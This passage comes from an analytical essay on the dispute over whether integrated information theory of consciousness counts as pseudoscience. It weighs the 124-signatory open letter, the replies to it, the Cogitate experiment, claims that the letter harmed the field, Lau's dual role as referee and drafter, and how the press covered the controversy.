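IIT-Concerned and colleagues concede that misrepresenting a theory does not make it unscientific. The charge of pseudoscience needs separate evidence for its two claims, that IIT is untestable and that IIT's proponents have misled people. Exaggerated headlines therefore cannot support the first claim, and the argument about Φ cannot support the second.

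If IIT's core claims are untestable, it may be enough to call them "non-scientific", the mildest of Hansson's terms. Metaphysics is also non-scientific, but philosophers who practise it are not doing pseudoscience unless they present it as science. Whether IIT is pseudoscience would then depend on how its proponents present it.

Tononi and Boly give the critics some support. They call IIT a "scientific, testable theory" and argue that this makes it "a testable scientific ontology", or account of what exists. In this account, only conscious entities genuinely exist, and humans have free will. It is hard to see how observations of sleeping brains could provide evidence about whether an unconscious object genuinely exists, so "testable" is an overstatement for this part of the theory.

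But scientists often overstate things, and most of those who do are not pseudoscientists. In July 2025, a few months after the comment appeared, Hansson revised his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry to explain the difference. He writes that pseudoscience comes with strategies that protect it from counterevidence. A palaeontologist who mistakes a dinosaur's thigh bone for a mammal's will discuss colleagues' objections and probably give way if the objections are strong enough, whereas a typical creationist will avoid the most important objections.

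IIT's axioms come closest to a protective strategy of this kind. Tononi and Boly call them "irrefutably true" and say that introspection confirms them, "provided their meaning is properly understood". A reader who checks and disagrees may therefore be told that they have misunderstood. Tononi and Boly also treat apparent counterexamples as confirmation. If someone imagines a flash and a bang as independent parts of an experience, Tononi and Boly reply that the experience is a "flashbang", which is a whole. Barrett and colleagues, by contrast, think it is reasonable to assume that every experience has a definite border, as one of the axioms states, but that this isn't obvious from introspection.

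The theory's proponents have treated their predictions about the brain differently. In the Cogitate experiment, they committed to predictions in advance, and the published results contradicted one of them. They have also revised their formula in successive versions of the theory. IIT is also hard to call a deviant doctrine, because the field has dozens of competing theories and no accepted one to deviate from. The evidence does not establish that IIT is pseudoscience, even if the comment is right about Φ.

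### The replies and the current state of the theory

Nature Neuroscience published two replies, "Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness? A clash of two paradigms" by Tononi and his colleagues, and "A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness" by Alex Gomez-Marin and Seth. The description of them here is based on a newspaper report and citations in a later paper.

The New York Times quoted Tononi and his colleagues as saying that the 2023 letter "had much fervor and little fact" and that the new comment "attempts damage control by adding some polish and a philosophy-of-science veneer". The first criticism has some basis, since the letter left terms undefined and included a mistaken citation on fetal consciousness. The second is less fair, because the comment supplied the missing definition, and researchers friendly to IIT also defend its premises about Φ.

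Barrett and colleagues cite both replies, along with other works, when they describe IIT as a theory in which consciousness is not a computation. Seth co-wrote that paper, so it is not an independent account of his reply. IIT's position on computation matters because the letter counted the idle grid's lack of "useful computation" against the theory. As Owen noted, this objection assumes that consciousness requires useful computation. IIT rejects that philosophical position, but rejecting it does not make a theory unscientific.

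IIT's sympathisers do not fully agree on what the theory implies. Tononi and Boly say that tiny causal structures outside the brain's main one would not be conscious "in any meaningful way". Barrett and colleagues conclude that IIT fills all of space with substrates of consciousness, nearly all of them minimal, and suggest calling these "proto-conscious". They see nothing unscientific in this because, they argue, every account of how consciousness relates to matter has implausible consequences.

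Barrett and colleagues also argue that a high Φ does not simply mean more consciousness. Because Φ applies to a single moment, they would describe a system's overall state with several numbers, such as its average Φ over time, how much its causal structure changes, and how complex that structure is. A huge idle grid would score highly only on average Φ. It would have a bare experience of space, with no sense of time passing. On this reading, the grid, whatever its size, would not have a richer conscious life than a human being.

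This makes the letter's most striking example less damaging but does not remove the problem. Tononi and Boly hold that an experience is a structure that exists "here and now" rather than a process, so a lack of change over time would not reduce what the grid experiences at any given moment. Barrett and colleagues also accept that it is unclear which aspect of experience Φ captures. That makes the theory harder to test, because researchers need to know what Φ is supposed to measure before they can check whether it does so correctly.

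## Harm to the field and the rules of scientific criticism

Whether 124 people should have called IIT pseudoscience in an open letter is a separate question from whether the label is correct. Venugopal's *IIT flame war* collects reactions that researchers posted on Twitter (now X) in September 2023. Diego Candia Rivera, for example, thought the label could fit IIT but called the letter unnecessary and "like a shame wall". Seth rejected the label but told New Scientist (2023) that there were "some legitimate questions" about how researchers present their theories to the public.

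### Claims of harm

A few days after the letter appeared, Chalmers wrote on X that IIT had many problems, but that calling it pseudoscience was "like dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute". He predicted "vast collateral damage" to the study of consciousness. In a follow-up that Daily Nous reproduced, he argued that when researchers call IIT pseudoscience loudly enough, policymakers take them to mean that all consciousness research is pseudoscience.

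Lau, who was working in Japan, told Snaprud that the comparison was "extremely insensitive" there. Some of the signatories worked at New York University, where Chalmers is a professor, and Lau said Chalmers had likened his junior colleagues' academic opinion to mass murder. Chalmers was describing the scale of the damage, not accusing anyone of murder, but his wording was at least as inflammatory as the letter's. He also had a stake in the dispute. He is an author of the Cogitate paper and, according to Ferrante and colleagues, helped develop the experiment's predictions. He declined to comment when Snaprud asked him about the post.

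Hoel feared the letter would bring a new "consciousness winter". In The Intrinsic Perspective he wrote that scientists dismissed the subject as bunk for most of the twentieth century, which he thought had set neuroscience back decades. He expected every outside critic of the field to use the letter against it. He also told Scientific American that researchers might start making their hypotheses "small and banal" to avoid being labeled pseudoscientists.

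Hoel and Chalmers made their forecasts within days of the letter, while Mudrik later described an actual incident. A few weeks after the letter came out, one of her doctoral students was due to defend a thesis before an examiner, a neurobiologist who did not work on consciousness. According to Mudrik, he began by asking why they were discussing the subject at all when they had just heard it was pseudoscience.

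The examiner had extended the charge of pseudoscience from one theory to the whole field, as Chalmers had predicted. But the evidence is a single remark, which Mudrik recounted to a journalist months later. She did not say whether the remark affected the student's result, and an examiner who already doubted the subject might have challenged it even without the letter.

Outsiders did use the letter, though not always in the way Hoel expected. A columnist in Mind Matters' *In Neuroscience Flap, Science Media Tackle “Pseudoscience” Claim* (2023) took the uproar as a sign that neuroscientists had an agenda of keeping abortion legal. The letter had made this reading possible by listing abortion among the issues that IIT could affect. The article's subtitle also called IIT "the leading theory of consciousness", the description the signatories wanted to correct.

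There is some evidence against a winter in consciousness research. More than 700 people attended the field's annual meeting in Tokyo in June 2024, and Nature published the Cogitate paper in April 2025. But people who go to such a meeting are already committed to the subject, so attendance is weak evidence of what policymakers or examiners in other fields think of it. Figures on grants, jobs and student applications would be better evidence, but Chalmers, Hoel and Mudrik offered none.

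### Why people signed

Brian Odegaard, a signatory at the University of Florida, worried about the same policymakers as Chalmers but drew the opposite conclusion. He and Megan Peters, one of the letter's drafters, had run a workshop in Washington to interest American funding agencies in consciousness research, and the officials' reactions had encouraged him. In his PAC Lab statement, he wrote that how researchers present their work to the public affects funding, students' career choices and scientific literacy.

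His complaint concerned claims made well before the headlines of June 2023. He quoted Koch calling IIT "the only really promising fundamental theory of consciousness" in 2010 and "the only dominant theory we have of consciousness" in 2017. Hoel had found no such language in the five news stories the letter cited, but Koch, one of IIT's best-known supporters, did use it. Both quotations overstate IIT's position, since it came fourth in both surveys of the field.

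Odegaard placed IIT "right on the edge" of what he considered acceptable, because it had inspired experiments he found valuable. He admitted that the first draft of the letter had few citations and little substantive criticism.

Renzo Lanfranco signed mainly because he thought IIT's core assumptions were untestable. His definition of pseudoscience was close to the one in the 2025 article, and he gave psychoanalysis as the most famous example. He and Odegaard also differed over panpsychism, the view that consciousness exists throughout the physical world. Odegaard asked his colleagues to "please stop pretending" that it was one of the field's best ideas, while Lanfranco wrote that IIT's openness to it "isn't a problem".

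In a comment on the Daily Nous post, Garret Merriam took no position on whether the criticism of IIT was correct. He thought Hoel's concern about a fragile field was backwards, because science earns trust by being "so ruthlessly self-critical" and a field that fails to police itself becomes less trustworthy. He added that this would not apply if the charge was unfair.

Merriam's argument therefore depends on whether the criticism is accurate. It supports public criticism of how Koch promoted IIT, because Odegaard could quote the exaggerations. It gives much less support to calling IIT "pseudoscience", a term the letter did not define or justify.

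### Results on stage, publicity and money

At the New York event in June 2023, Mudrik presented the results with a green rectangle for each one that matched a theory's prediction and a red rectangle for each one that did not. IIT got the most green rectangles. Peters, who was in the audience, thought the presentation was like a horse race. She objected that Mudrik's team had taken new results to the public and journalists before independent researchers could review them.

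The display supports her complaint. Anyone who counted rectangles would give each result equal weight, even though some tests were much more informative than others.

Hoel replied that publicity before peer review is normal for a large project. That is true, but the public had the results for 22 months before Nature published the paper. The consortium had registered its predictions in advance and published its methods in a journal, which made it harder to change the tests to suit the results. Independent reviewers still had to check the analysis and the conclusions.

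Chalmers, who had helped organise the event, later agreed with part of Peters's criticism. He told Snaprud that the organisers had wanted public attention and had succeeded "perhaps a little too well". Some articles described the theories as winners and losers, and he thought this helped to set off the controversy. In hindsight, he said, it might have been better to release the results more quietly at first.

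The signatories are open to a similar criticism. They wanted to reach policymakers and funders, and posted a one-page letter before any journal had reviewed it. Their full argument appeared 18 months later.

Lau blamed the way the field is funded more than any one person. "It's all personal connections, all about what's in the media," he said. Public agencies have spent relatively little on consciousness research, so private foundations matter more. They include the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which paid for the Cogitate experiment, and Tiny Blue Dot, whose chief scientist is Koch. Lau argued that researchers promote their findings to journalists, who exaggerate them, and that these false success stories lead funders to support bad science, IIT in particular.

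Koch's roles as a public advocate of IIT and as chief scientist of a foundation that funds research in the same field are a reasonable cause for concern. But Lau gave no figures showing that publicity had directed money towards IIT. Templeton also supported work on competing theories. The Cogitate experiment tested GNWT alongside IIT, and Odegaard himself was working on a Templeton-funded project to test ideas from higher-order theory.

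### Signatures and arguments

Seth worried that some people would read the letter as "theory-policing by appeal to authority", and that others would use it as an excuse to dismiss IIT without working out what they thought of it. Lau answered that the public needs to hear expert opinion and that the letter "was not meant to be a review of scientific debate". He had told Scientific American it would be useful for people to know that "a significant minority" of researchers were willing to sign.

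Kleiner linked to an article about *A Hundred Authors Against Einstein*, a 1931 collection of attacks on relativity. The comparison shows that a theory can survive many opponents, but it has no bearing on whether IIT is a good theory.

The letter's 124 signatures are relevant to whether IIT is a leading theory, since that depends partly on what researchers think of it, and they show that many researchers objected to how others had presented it. Whether IIT can be tested, however, does not depend on how many people think it can. A letter is also a worse measure of opinion than a survey, because only those who agree sign it and nobody can tell how many others declined. People such as Odegaard and Lanfranco also signed for different reasons, which the total does not show.

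Bayne called the letter "unprecedented" in The Conversation's *Nobody knows how consciousness works*. In a passage Owen quotes on the Blog of the APA, Bayne also described it as an attempt to "deplatform" IIT. Bayne argued that if the theory was bankrupt, the ordinary mechanisms of science would show it. Owen feared that people would discard IIT because of a label, without analysing or testing it.

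IIT's proponents continued to publish, including in Nature Neuroscience, so "deplatform" is too strong. Bayne's appeal to the ordinary mechanisms of science also does not address part of the complaint. Critics had been publishing objections to IIT for years, and the signatories thought that journalists and funders were not hearing them.

This was a good reason to address the public, but the signatories could have done so by explaining those objections. On Daily Nous, Marc Champagne asked why researchers could not debate their ideas in journals, and another reader pointed out that journals are behind paywalls. A free public summary of a published argument would have dealt with both concerns. Instead, the signatories called the theory pseudoscience before they had published their detailed argument.

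Odegaard, who signed the letter, received an email warning of "personal and professional consequences" and wrote that he had lost sleep every night since the letter came out. He disliked being associated with every other signatory's motives and with hostile comments from both sides, but he accepted that anyone who signs a public statement must take the criticism that follows. His account is anecdotal, like Mudrik's, but it shows that signatories came under pressure as well as people who worked on IIT.

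### A referee who helped write the letter

Lau criticised the Cogitate experiment first as one of Nature's referees and then, while the paper was still under review, as a drafter of the letter.

Having a rival theory did not make Lau unsuitable as a referee. The field is small, many people qualified to judge such a paper have their own theories, and an editor can allow for a known bias. One of his main objections was technical and applied to both theories. According to The New York Times, he thought the consortium had not carefully specified where in the brain it would test each prediction. Ryota Kanai, a researcher who called the project "a commendable effort", agreed with the criticisms in Lau's review.

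Lau's decision to post the review online is harder to judge. Journals usually expect referees to keep their reports confidential, partly to protect editors from outside pressure. But the consortium had already made its manuscript public, so he revealed no secret results, and posting the review let others check his reasoning. All the reviews of the paper are now public.

Helping to write the letter created a clearer conflict. A referee gives an editor independent advice and should be willing to change it if the authors answer the objections. This is difficult for someone who has publicly campaigned on the same point, because changing the advice would contradict the campaign. A referee who wants to campaign can avoid the conflict by withdrawing from the review first. Nature accepted the paper after several rounds of revision, despite Lau's opposition.

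### How the news described the dispute

Scientific American, which republished Nature's news report, said the letter had "caused an uproar". In The Conversation, the philosopher Philip Goff wrote that "civil war" had broken out. Several of the letter's critics, including Seth, Bayne and Owen, also doubted IIT, so the dispute was not simply between the theory's supporters and opponents.

In early coverage, Scientific American and New Scientist both reported that Seth did not support IIT, and Daily Nous noted that some people who objected to the letter had criticised the theory themselves. Goff explained that both sides feared for the field's credibility, but he did not mention that some objectors rejected IIT. Much of his research is on panpsychism, so he also had views of his own to defend, and he ended by praising IIT for combining science with philosophy.

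The New York Times did not make this distinction in its April 2025 report. It quoted Tononi's reply to the Nature Neuroscience article but did not mention the one Seth co-wrote, and it presented Seth only as an admirer of the Cogitate experiment. A reader could easily have concluded that only IIT's proponents objected to the label.

The division was also older than the letter. Kanai wrote that the field had been growing more polarised for about a decade, largely since the introduction of IIT. He thought some of the theory's enthusiasts had treated traditional cognitive neuroscience as outdated, while many experimental researchers saw IIT as a set of audacious claims in showy mathematical language.

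### Lau's departure and the 2025 review

The organisers of the 2024 meeting in Tokyo scheduled no open discussion of the dispute. Mudrik and Lau met face to face for the first time since the dispute began in a crowd outside the lecture hall, and let Snaprud listen. Mudrik told Lau that his choice of words affected many people. Lau agreed that there was "obviously a cost", but said that young researchers needed to know what they were getting into.

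He then told her that he was leaving consciousness research. He thought the field was "doomed" because media marketing had become more important than scientific merit, and he did not want to train more young people for it. He had accepted a job running a brain-imaging laboratory at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, where he planned to study the brain without dealing with consciousness. Mudrik called his departure "a loss for all of us", but he disagreed. He nonetheless co-wrote the March 2025 article and was still commenting on the Cogitate results that April.

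In October 2025, Mudrik and Seth published a review of the field with Axel Cleeremans, who had signed the letter. They write that consciousness research is gradually moving from a search for brain activity that accompanies experience towards theories that experiments can test (Cleeremans 2025). They expect breakthroughs to come from developing such theories, from adversarial collaborations and from large studies across many laboratories, among other methods.

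The review shows that a signatory and two of the letter's critics could agree on how the field should proceed. It is weak evidence of a wider reconciliation, because Mudrik had said in 2023 that some signatories were close collaborators and friends. Researchers can also agree that theories of consciousness should be testable and still disagree about whether IIT is.
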